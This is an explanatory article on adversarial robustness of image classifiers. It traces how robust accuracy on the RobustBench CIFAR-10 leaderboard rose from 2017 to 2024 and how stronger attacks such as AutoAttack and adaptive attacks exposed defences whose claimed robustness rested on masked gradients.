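# What raised robust accuracy on adversarial robustness leaderboards since 2017

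## What does a robust-accuracy score measure?

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. Researchers usually judge it by its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test pictures that it labels correctly. Adversarial robustness is stricter because it requires the classifier to keep the correct label when somebody slightly alters the picture to make it fail. A public leaderboard, RobustBench, has ranked classifiers by adversarial robustness since 2020. On its main list for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the best score is 73.71%, against 44.04% for the 2017–18 method that serves as the baseline. The meaning of these scores depends on which alterations the rules allow and how thoroughly somebody has searched for ones that make the classifier fail.

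### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which used it for a test image with an imperceptible, non-random change that alters a network's prediction. The meaning has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates it with a picture of a panda that the network labels correctly and a copy that looks identical to a person but gets a different label. The 2013 experiments also showed that images made to fool one network often fool another, even one trained on different pictures, so the weakness is not specific to one set of weights.

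A threat model defines which changes the attacker may make. Most work in this field uses the L-infinity threat model, in which the attacker may change every pixel value at once, but none by more than a budget ε. Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. On the CIFAR-10 list, ε is 8/255, or about 3% of the range, so a value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. On the ImageNet list, ε is 4/255, or about 1.6%. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, with 10,000 of them set aside for testing. ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

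An ordinary network on the CIFAR-10 list labels 94.78% of clean test images correctly, but 0.0% when an attacker makes changes of this size. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explained why with a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. If the attacker moves each of n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so at 8/255 the shift is about 96 times the average weight size. Random noise of the same size does far less because its effects cancel out on average.

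For a neural network, Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient of the loss in place of the weights. Training reduces the loss, and the gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method, the simplest attack discussed here, moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that increases the loss.

The threat model excludes many changes, such as rotations, colour shifts and stickers on road signs. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the leaderboard, calls resistance to small pixel changes necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

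### Projected gradient descent, as attack and as training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, δ the perturbation and L the loss. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which searches for weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation.

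Exact solutions to the inner problem are out of reach for large networks, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats this step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The attacker computes the gradient at the current image and moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. With α = 2 and ε = 8, in units of 1/255, a pixel value of 100 goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108 if every step is upwards, and the projection then keeps it at 108.

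For CIFAR-10 they trained with those same settings. They started each image in a batch from a random point within the budget, ran seven PGD steps, and then updated the weights as usual, using cross-entropy loss on the attacked images. Because the weights keep changing, each image has to be attacked again every time it is used. This procedure with nothing added is plain PGD training. Each weight update takes eight gradient computations, where normal training takes one. Later methods have changed the loss (TRADES, for instance, penalises predictions that change under attack), the data or the network, but the best of them still attack each batch before updating the weights.

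A wide network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. Trained with this process, it reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack. Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, so they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture has held up rather well for their own network, as the next figures show.

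### Upper bounds and lower bounds

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note, so evaluators run an attack and count the images the classifier still labels correctly. A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, but a failed attack may have missed a harmful perturbation. The measured score is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

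Stronger attacks lowered the bound for the network of Mądry and colleagues. The same weights gave 56.1% accuracy against the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty. The version on the leaderboard scores 44.04% under a stronger set of attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe the asymmetry behind this: one working attack refutes a defence, while the defender would have to show that no attack can work.

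Certified methods give a lower bound on true robust accuracy. One of the simplest, interval bound propagation, starts from the range of values each pixel can take within the budget and computes, layer by layer, lower and upper bounds on the value of each unit in the network. The final bounds give a guaranteed minimum for the margin between the correct class and each other class. If all these minimums are positive, no perturbation within the budget can change the predicted label.

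Such proofs use ranges that are wider than what can really happen, so images that are in fact safe may fail the test. How many fail depends on the proof method. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) checked one small CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 with three methods. Interval bounds, for which the network had been optimised, certified 26.66% of the test images, while two methods that usually give tighter bounds certified 17.32% and 8.56%. All three figures are valid lower bounds on the network's robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues leave lower bounds out of their standard evaluation because such bounds often understate robustness badly, especially for networks trained without certification.

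One entry on the CIFAR-10 list, a five-layer network from Zhang and colleagues, has both an upper and a lower bound on its robust accuracy. Its accuracy is 32.64% under attack and 32.24% provably, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points, or 40 test images. The trade-off is a low clean accuracy of 44.73%. The leading entry scores 73.71% under attack but has no proven lower bound.

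### The four attacks in AutoAttack

A weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is, so a fair ranking must test every classifier with the same strong attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack for this purpose, with all settings fixed in advance. RobustBench runs AutoAttack's four attacks in order, each only on the images that the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier ones.

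The first is Auto-PGD (APGD) with cross-entropy loss. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and its success depends heavily on that choice. APGD starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at set points over 100 iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the best image so far.

The second attack keeps this search and changes the loss. Cross-entropy has an awkward property: when a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient rounds to zero and the search has no direction to follow. Anyone can produce this effect by multiplying the logits, the network's raw class scores, by a large constant, which leaves every label as it was. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

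$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_{\text{rival}} - z_{\text{correct}}}{z_{\text{1st}} - z_{\text{3rd}}}$$

The numerator of the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is the highest other logit minus the logit of the correct class, so it is positive when the model misclassifies the input. The denominator is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so multiplying all the logits by a positive constant doesn't change the loss. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant that aims at nine wrong classes in turn, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10.

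The third attack, targeted FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the network assign an image to a given wrong class. It succeeds if that perturbation is no larger than ε. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image, checks the network's output scores and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries per image.

The *RobustBench* documentation, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes a small run of the first two attack types on 50 images. The network initially labels 46 correctly. APGD with cross-entropy fools it on 19 of these, and the DLR version then fools it on one of the remaining 27. Robust accuracy is therefore 26 of 50, or 52%, compared with 58% under an ordinary PGD attack.

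The four attacks are combined because they fail on different models. In tests on 49 models, Croce and Hein found that targeted APGD with DLR was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, while each of the others was at least 59 points behind on its worst model. Chance has little effect on the scores, which varied by about 0.02 points when Croce and colleagues repeated the whole evaluation with four random seeds.

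### Gradient masking and the entry rules

Three of the four attacks follow gradients, so a defence can look strong just by making gradients useless, which is called gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist but are harder to find with gradients. This can happen unintentionally. For example, Croce and Hein tested a model on which APGD with cross-entropy left 79.67% accuracy, close to its clean accuracy of 81.30%, while the full AutoAttack left 40.22%. Dividing that model's logits by a constant made ordinary PGD far more effective against it.

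Athalye and colleagues traced unreliable gradients in purpose-built defences to three sources. Some defences contain operations without a usable derivative, such as rounding pixel values to a few levels. Others add randomness at prediction time, so a gradient from one run misleads the attacker in the next. A third group runs a long iterative computation inside the classifier, which makes gradients vanish or explode. To get around these obstacles, the attacker can, respectively, substitute a smooth approximation when computing gradients, average over many random draws, or rewrite the problem in other variables. Athalye and colleagues used these methods to defeat most of the defences they examined. But these attacks are adaptive, so someone has to tailor them to each defence, which a fixed test cannot do.

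RobustBench therefore restricts which classifiers may enter. A classifier must generally have non-zero gradients, must give the same output every time for the same input, and must not run an optimisation loop while classifying. A randomised classifier can label the same image differently between runs, so its robust accuracy would also need another definition. Croce and colleagues admit that the rules may discourage research on the excluded kinds of defence, and that randomness can help to obtain certificates. They judged a reliable ranking more important than an open one, which seems right for a table meant for comparison. Entrants also need a public paper and normally have to share their trained weights so that the maintainers can run AutoAttack themselves.

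### Reading a leaderboard row

These rows come from the CIFAR-10 list of RobustBench as it stood in April 2026.

| Rank and entry | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known | Flag | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% | no | no |
| 2. MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% | no | yes |
| 11. WideResNet-70-16 (2021) | 92.23% | 66.58% | 66.56% | no | yes |
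| 79. Plain PGD training | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% | unknown | no |
| 94. k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% | yes | no |

WideResNet is the usual network family in this work, and the two numbers after the name give its depth and width multiplier. The AutoAttack column gives the standard score. "Best known" is the lowest score from any attack, including those from outside the project. Every valid attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lowest score is the better estimate, and entries are ranked by it. MeanSparse, which inserts an extra operation into the top entry's network, has a higher AutoAttack score than that entry but ranks second because an attack adapted to the operation lowered its accuracy to 73.10%.

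The flag means that AutoAttack may have overestimated a model's robustness. It appears when Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. An attacker with full access to the network should do at least as well as one without it, so a further drop suggests masked gradients. The rule goes back to the k-winners-take-all model, where Square Attack lowered the score by more than 10 points and 30 restarts then cut it from 18.50% to 7.40%. A missing flag is weaker evidence than it looks, since MeanSparse has none, and many older rows are marked "unknown".

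The extra-data mark is the easiest to misread because it covers only real images from outside the benchmark's training set, not images from a generative model. The top entry used 300 million synthetic images, about 6,000 times the size of CIFAR-10's training set, and does not have the mark. Filtering the list for models without extra data therefore returns networks trained on 50,000 images alongside networks trained on hundreds of millions, and only the small note under each title distinguishes them. The marking is also not entirely consistent, since MeanSparse has the mark and the network underneath it does not. According to the same notes, a few entries use a budget of 0.031, slightly under 8/255.

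The columns mean the same thing for ImageNet, but the score comes from a fixed random sample of 5,000 validation images because attacking all 50,000 would take too long. Entrants may choose their own image resolution, but the budget is 4/255 at every resolution.

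## How far did the CIFAR-10 score rise, and when?

The best robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 list, measured on 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, rose by 29.67 percentage points, from 44.04% for a network first published in June 2017 to 73.71% for one first published in April 2024. More than half of the rise came with two papers that appeared between January and May 2019.

### The record series

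Eight papers mark the main steps, starting with the 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues. The second, *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced the TRADES loss. The next three used real images from outside CIFAR-10 for training: *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* by Carmon and colleagues, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* by Gowal and colleagues, and *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* by Rebuffi and colleagues. The latest three used images from generative models instead: *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* by Wang and colleagues, *Robust Principles* by Peng and colleagues, and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by Bartoldson and colleagues.

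The scores below come from RobustBench as it stood in April 2026. WRN stands for WideResNet, and RaWRN is a redesigned version of it.

| First published | Paper | Network | Images added to CIFAR-10 | Clean | Robust | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% | – |
| January 2019 | TRADES | WRN-34-10 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% | 9.04 |
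| May 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | real | 89.69% | 59.53% | 6.45 |
| October 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | real | 91.10% | 65.87% | 6.34 |
| March 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | real | 92.23% | 66.56% | 0.69 |
| February 2023 | Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% | 4.13 |
| August 2023 | Peng and colleagues | RaWRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.27% | 71.07% | 0.38 |
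| April 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% | 2.64 |

Each date is the month the paper first appeared, usually as a preprint. Conference and leaderboard dates are later. The leaderboard lists the 2017 paper under a 2018 conference, for example. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports that the network of Bartoldson and colleagues took first place in July 2024, three months after the preprint.

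The table leaves out a few smaller steps. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* came out in the same month as TRADES, and its network scores 54.92%. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reached 60.04% in April 2020. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* reached 60.65% in October 2020, the same month Gowal and colleagues published a much higher score.

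### One attack for every row

The first three papers came out before AutoAttack appeared in March 2020, so their scores come from Croce and colleagues, who later ran the attack on the older networks. Before AutoAttack, each paper had chosen its own attack and settings. AutoAttack gave a lower figure than the original paper for almost every model, so a series built from the published numbers would have reflected differences between attacks as much as differences between networks.

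The rows are comparable, with two small exceptions. First, the TRADES network uses a budget of 0.031, or about 7.9/255, while the others use 8/255. A smaller budget can only help the score, but a difference of about 1% is unlikely to explain much of a nine-point gain. Second, Gowal and colleagues and Rebuffi and colleagues also ran an attack called MultiTargeted, which lowered their AutoAttack scores from 65.88% to 65.87% (one test image) and from 66.58% to 66.56% (two test images).

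The records show only the best network at each date, and most models on the list score far below them. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 98 defended models on the CIFAR-10 list in July 2026, with a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%, about the level of TRADES. Nineteen of the 98 score below the 2017 baseline, although their papers came later. A few of these were designed for goals other than the highest score, such as faster training or a provable guarantee.

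The choice of column matters more than either exception. The table uses the lowest score from any known attack, and a series built from the AutoAttack column alone would have a different shape. In October 2021, *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points* described a network with an AutoAttack score of 71.28%, which would have been a record by almost five points. The leaderboard flags that score as potentially unreliable. The network was built on an earlier one from Rebuffi and colleagues, and perturbations computed on the earlier network lowered the new network's score to 64.20%, below that of the earlier network. If the 71.28% had stood, neither paper from 2023 would have set a record, and the second climb would not have begun until 2024. The choice of column also explains why Bunzel names MeanSparse as the most robust model, while the leaderboard ranks it second.

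### Two climbs and two standstills

No listed model from 2018 beats the 2017 baseline. From January 2019 to October 2020 the record rose 21.83 points, nearly three quarters of its total gain. TRADES and the network of Carmon and colleagues, whose papers appeared four months apart, added 15.49 of those points. Over the following 17 months the record rose only about one point, to 60.65%, before Gowal and colleagues beat it by more than five points. A copy of RobustBench from the winter of 2020–21 lists two networks from their paper at the top, at 65.87% and 62.76%, and the best network from any other group at 60.65%.

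Rebuffi and colleagues then raised the record by only 0.69 points, to 66.56%, in March 2021, and nobody beat it for 23 months. Croce and colleagues still listed that score first in early 2022.

Meanwhile, networks trained without extra real images were catching up with the record. The best of these scored 57.14% in October 2020. In March 2021 Rebuffi and colleagues reached 64.58% with a million generated images, and in October 2021 *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* reached 66.10% with 100 million. That was less than half a point below the record, although clean accuracy was 88.74%, compared with the record holder's 92.23%. The overall record doesn't show this progress because it didn't rise until February 2023, when a network using generated images overtook the best one using extra real images.

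That network, from Wang and colleagues, began the second climb with a gain of 4.13 points. Peng and colleagues added 0.38 points six months later, and Bartoldson and colleagues added 2.64 in April 2024, for a total of 7.15 points in 14 months. An early-2024 copy of the full leaderboard, which Carlini pasted into a test question for language models, fits these dates. It lists Peng and colleagues' network first, at 71.07%.

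The smallest gains in the table may reflect sampling error. A step of 0.38 points is 38 test images, and the sampling error of an accuracy near 71% on 10,000 images is about 0.45 points. A new test set of the same size could plausibly have reversed the order of the two networks from 2023. All entries are tested on the same 10,000 images, so comparisons between them are somewhat more precise than this figure suggests. The larger steps, which range from 2.64 to 9.04 points, are too big for sampling error to explain.

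Scores rose much less among networks trained only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 images. TRADES scored 53.08% in January 2019, and the best such network on the April 2026 list, from a paper published in 2024, scores 58.09%. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, 2023) charts a separate series for 2018 to 2022. It includes the version of Gowal and colleagues' network trained without extra images, at 57.20%, followed by two higher scores, 60.07% and 61.10%, that are not on the leaderboard. Even 61.10% was more than five points below the overall record at the time.

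### No new record since April 2024

The score of 73.71% was still first in the April 2026 copy of the leaderboard and in the model list that Croce and colleagues published with their software on 22 May 2026. By then it had been first for 25 months, two months longer than the March 2021 score was.

However, the list has almost stopped growing. It had 45 defended models in the winter of 2020–21, 94 in early 2024 and 98 by April 2026. The four new models came from two papers, the one by Bartoldson and colleagues and the one on MeanSparse, and all four entered the top seven. Bunzel also counted 98 models in July 2026, none published after 2024. The absence of better entries since then is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has trained a better network.

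At least one paper claims a higher score. At the AAAI conference in 2025, Wu and colleagues reported 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean accuracy under the same threat model. They used a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. It had about 302 million parameters (adjustable weights), and they trained it with the TRADES loss on the 50 million generated images that Wang and colleagues had released. On these figures, it beats the leaderboard's best network by 1.26 points in robust accuracy and 2.08 in clean accuracy.

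The result is credible but less well verified than those in the table. Wu and colleagues ran AutoAttack themselves, and the network is not on the leaderboard, so the maintainers have not evaluated it separately. The paper's detailed results give 74.94% rather than the headline 74.97%, a negligible difference. If the score holds up, the record has risen since April 2024, but by less than in either earlier climb.

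### Clean accuracy rose as well

A classifier can gain robustness by giving up accuracy on unaltered ("clean") images. TRADES did this to some extent, scoring 2.22 points lower than the baseline on clean images and 9.04 points higher under attack. After TRADES, each row of the table improves on the previous one in both clean and robust accuracy. Over the whole series, clean accuracy rose 6.54 points, from 87.14% to 93.68%.

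Most of the rise in robust accuracy must therefore come from images that the baseline labelled correctly without an attack but mislabelled under one. The baseline labels 8,714 of the 10,000 test images correctly, and AutoAttack makes it mislabel 4,310 of those, or 49%. The 2024 network labels 9,368 correctly, and AutoAttack makes it mislabel 1,997 of those, or 21%.

How much clean accuracy a robust network loses depends on which ordinary network it is compared with. The ordinary network on the leaderboard, a WRN-28-10, scores 94.78%, 1.10 points above the 2024 record holder. But the WRN-28-10 is fairly small and was trained in the usual way, while the record holder is far larger and learned from 300 million additional images. Bunzel compares robust models with the best ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10, which scores 99.50%. The record holder is 5.82 points below that and mislabels 6.32% of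 clean images, compared with 0.50% for the best ordinary classifier.

Some entries recover part of this loss by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. The one with the highest clean accuracy on RobustBench scores 95.23%, but its robust accuracy is 68.06%, more than five points below the record.

### Several things changed at almost every step

Few neighbouring rows in the table differ in only one respect, so the table is not enough to confirm that a new loss raised the score first, then real images, then generated ones, as the order of the records suggests. Carmon and colleagues added real images but also used a different network from the one in the TRADES row. Gowal and colleagues kept using real images but enlarged the network from about 36 million parameters to 267 million. Wang and colleagues kept that size but replaced the real images with generated ones.

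Two steps look easier to attribute to a single change. The baseline and TRADES share a network and a training set, so the loss is the obvious difference between them, apart from the slightly smaller budget. Peng and colleagues used the same number of generated images as Wang and colleagues but changed the design of the network. But the table omits training details, such as length and learning rate, that can also affect the score.

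The last step changed the most factors at once. According to Wu and colleagues, Bartoldson and colleagues used a somewhat larger network than Wang and colleagues, six times as many generated images, and a better generative model to make them, and they trained for 10,000 epochs (the usual unit of training length) instead of 2,000. Measuring how much each change contributed to that step's 2.64-point gain, or to the 29.67-point gain across the whole series, requires experiments that vary one factor and hold the others fixed.

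## How much claimed robustness disappeared under stronger attacks?

Many defences published between 2017 and 2020 lost most of their claimed robustness when people other than their developers attacked them. Plain PGD training and TRADES lost only about three points each. Several methods with higher claimed robustness ended up below plain PGD training, some close to zero.

### Nine defences from one conference

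Athalye and colleagues examined the defences from the ICLR 2018 machine-learning conference that were said to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. They left out two defences with provable guarantees and one said to be robust only against attackers without such access. Of the remaining nine, seven relied on unusable gradients. The attacks partially broke one of these seven and completely broke the other six, leaving those six with accuracy between 0% and 9%. The two defences that held up both used adversarial training. One of them, plain PGD training, had 47% accuracy under attack.

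Thermometer encoding had one of the highest claimed robust accuracies. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that on a ten-level scale 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Because the row changes only in jumps, the network has no usable gradient with respect to the pixels. The developers therefore wrote their own attack for encoded images and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network trained against it.

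Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's output but replaced it with a smooth ramp to compute gradients, a method they called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It cut accuracy to 30%, well below the 47% of plain PGD training, because the network had learned to resist only a weak attack. In the original results, adversarial examples made on a different network had already lowered accuracy to 67%, which was a warning sign of masked gradients and meant the 80% could not have been right.

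### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

Developers responded by testing more carefully. Almost none had tried adaptive attacks in 2017 and about a third had in 2018, but by 2020 nearly all did. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the newer defences were more robust. It covered thirteen defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences, each chosen to illustrate a different idea, and reported the results for all of them. The attacks circumvented every defence and in most cases reduced accuracy to that of a baseline model. The developers of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

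Many developers had tested their defence with an adaptive attack that broke an earlier one, but had not adjusted the attack to fit. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. One defence combined several networks, each trained to split the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in a different way, and determined the class from the pattern of their outputs. Its developers reported 57% robust accuracy, but their code passed the outputs through a chain of exponentials and logarithms that made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed those steps and changed the loss, which cut accuracy to below 20%. They then targeted each wrong class in turn, with five random starts for each, and accuracy fell below 5%.

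Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences with distinctive designs and left out ordinary adversarial training, so the failure of all thirteen does not give a failure rate for the whole field. They also stressed that no single attack would have worked on all of them.

### How a weak attack produced a score of 50%

The k-winners-take-all defence shows in detail how a false score comes about. Its developers changed the activation function, the simple operation that a network applies to the outputs of each layer. Theirs keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero:

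$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest outputs} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a layer produces 5.0, 3.1, 3.0 and 1.0, and k is 2. The function passes on 5.0, 3.1, 0 and 0. If the third output rises by just 0.2, to 3.2, the function passes on 5.0, 0, 3.2 and 0 instead. An attacker can't predict this switch from the gradient, because the third output has no effect until it overtakes the second. The developers wanted this behaviour because it deprives a gradient-based attack of directions to follow. They reported that a small network, a ResNet-18, reached 13.1% robust accuracy with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training.

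They had run their gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, with no restarts. They had also tried adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy of the network, which they called the strongest attack available without gradients. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed. Such transferred examples usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claimed robust accuracy of 50% or less.

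Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down instead of climbing, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by luck. They then plotted the network's scores along a random direction, changing the input by no more than 0.1%. The curve was flat except for sudden jumps. A gradient computed on a flat stretch doesn't describe the jumps, where all the useful changes happen.

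The attackers solved this by averaging over a larger neighbourhood. At each step they drew 20,000 random perturbations with a spread of 8/255 and used them to estimate the average direction in which the loss rose. Over 100 steps, this takes about two million evaluations per image. That is a lot of computation, but the attack is limited only in how much it can change the image, not in computing time. Accuracy fell to 0% for the network with ordinary training and to 0.16% for the one with adversarial training. The defence had made adversarial training less effective, because a network learns little about resisting adversarial examples when the training attack rarely finds them.

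### The same attack on about fifty models

This kind of work takes an expert's time for every defence. Croce and Hein instead ran AutoAttack, with fixed settings, on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Their main comparison covers 49 deterministic models. For 48 of them, AutoAttack gave a lower score than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's score was 0.03 points higher, but the model's developers had used an attack with 180 restarts that needed far more computation. Croce and Hein also adapted AutoAttack to randomised defences, where seven of nine results fell by more than 10 points.

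The main results include 28 CIFAR-10 models under the L-infinity threat model. Robust accuracy changed by less than 6 points for eighteen of them and fell by at least 11.5 points for the other ten. Replacing a decent attack with a good one should lower robust accuracy by a few points, but losses of 20 or 30 points suggest that the original attack did not work.

The table lists eight of the 28. Feature scattering and adversarial interpolation are variants of adversarial training that choose the perturbations differently. The hidden-space defence constrains the network's internal features, and Jacobian regularisation shapes the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to the pixels. The third column gives the result of running only one part of AutoAttack, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy (the usual training loss).

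| Defence | Claimed | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Full AutoAttack | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.04% | 3.00 |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 55.28% | 53.08% | 3.35 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.53% | 2.97 |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 36.64% | 23.96 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.40% | 36.45% | 32.25 |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 18.50% | 33.90 |
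| Hidden-space restriction | 32.32% | 8.16% | 0.28% | 32.04 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.26% | 15.24 |

Croce and Hein collected the claimed figures from the original papers, some of which report results on only part of the test set. They list 47.04% for plain PGD training, slightly above the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues published for a 20-step attack. Measured from 45.8%, the loss is only 1.8 points. The k-winners-take-all model in the table is a DenseNet-121, whereas Tramèr and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18.

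The third column helps to explain why the claims were wrong. For feature scattering, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 64.42%, higher than the developers had claimed. When Croce and Hein kept the search method but switched to the targeted difference of logits ratio loss, accuracy fell to 37.29%. The choice of loss therefore accounts for nearly all of the false robustness. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 59.12%, which was lower than Auto-PGD achieved with cross-entropy. Thermometer encoding showed the same warning sign. For Jacobian regularisation, however, cross-entropy was enough to reduce accuracy to 2.06%, so the original attack probably just searched poorly.

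### What the false claims did to the record

If all these claims had held up, the CIFAR-10 record would have been 68.7% in September 2019, when adversarial interpolation appeared. The best score from that time that has held up is 59.53%, and no network on the list passed 68.7% under AutoAttack until February 2023. The AutoAttack record rose by more than 14 points between September 2019 and 2024, when it reached 73.71%. Measured from the false record of 68.7%, the gain would have been only about five points.

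Better attacks exposed false claims of robustness but did not contribute to the 29.67-point rise from the 2017 baseline to the 2024 record. A stronger attack can only lower a network's score, and RobustBench tests both networks with the same attack, AutoAttack. The rise would be overstated only if AutoAttack overestimated the newer network's robustness by more than the baseline's.

### Where AutoAttack gave too high a score

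On the April 2026 list, 16 of the 98 defended models have a best known score below their AutoAttack score. For eleven of them, the difference is 0.01 to 0.13 points and comes from the MultiTargeted attack, which the models' own developers ran. All eleven are conventional adversarially trained networks.

The other five models have unusual designs. The k-winners-take-all model lost a further 11.10 points, a 2021 network with a neural ODE block lost 7.08, and two MeanSparse models lost 3.14 and 2.18. The fifth, MixedNUTS, combines a robust network with an ordinary one. Its developers adapted AutoAttack to the combination, which lowered the score by 0.37 points. The 2017 baseline and the 2024 record holder are conventional networks, so any remaining error in their scores is more likely to be a fraction of a point than several points. This is uncertain because the list does not show how hard anyone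 has tried to lower the scores of the other 82 models.

MeanSparse is the most important of these cases because it briefly looked like a new record. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, took networks that others had already trained and inserted an extra operation before each activation function, with no further training. The operation uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel (one of the parallel sets of features within a layer), measured on the training images:

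$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}} - \mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For example, with μ = 1.0, σ = 0.5 and α = 0.2, every value between 0.9 and 1.1 becomes 1.0. Amini and colleagues reasoned that small variations around the mean carry little information about the correct label, so removing them would hurt an attacker more than the classifier. On Bartoldson and colleagues' network, the AutoAttack score rose by 1.57 points and clean accuracy hardly changed.

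However, the output is constant inside the band around the mean, so the gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues acknowledged that this masks gradients and ran two checks on a ResNet-18, with α set to 0.2. Under Square Attack, accuracy was 60.30% with the operation and 57.37% without it. They also designed an adaptive attack that avoided changes the operation would cancel. Accuracy under this attack was 53.56%, slightly below the 53.89% under ordinary PGD and still above the unmodified network's 51.56%.

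Neither check was strong enough. The adaptive attack avoided the zero gradients but did not replace them. Square Attack was far weaker on this network than Auto-PGD, which left robust accuracy at 50.37%, so it was unlikely to fool the network on many images that Auto-PGD had missed. This is probably also why RobustBench did not flag MeanSparse as unreliable, since the flag depends on Square Attack finding additional failures.

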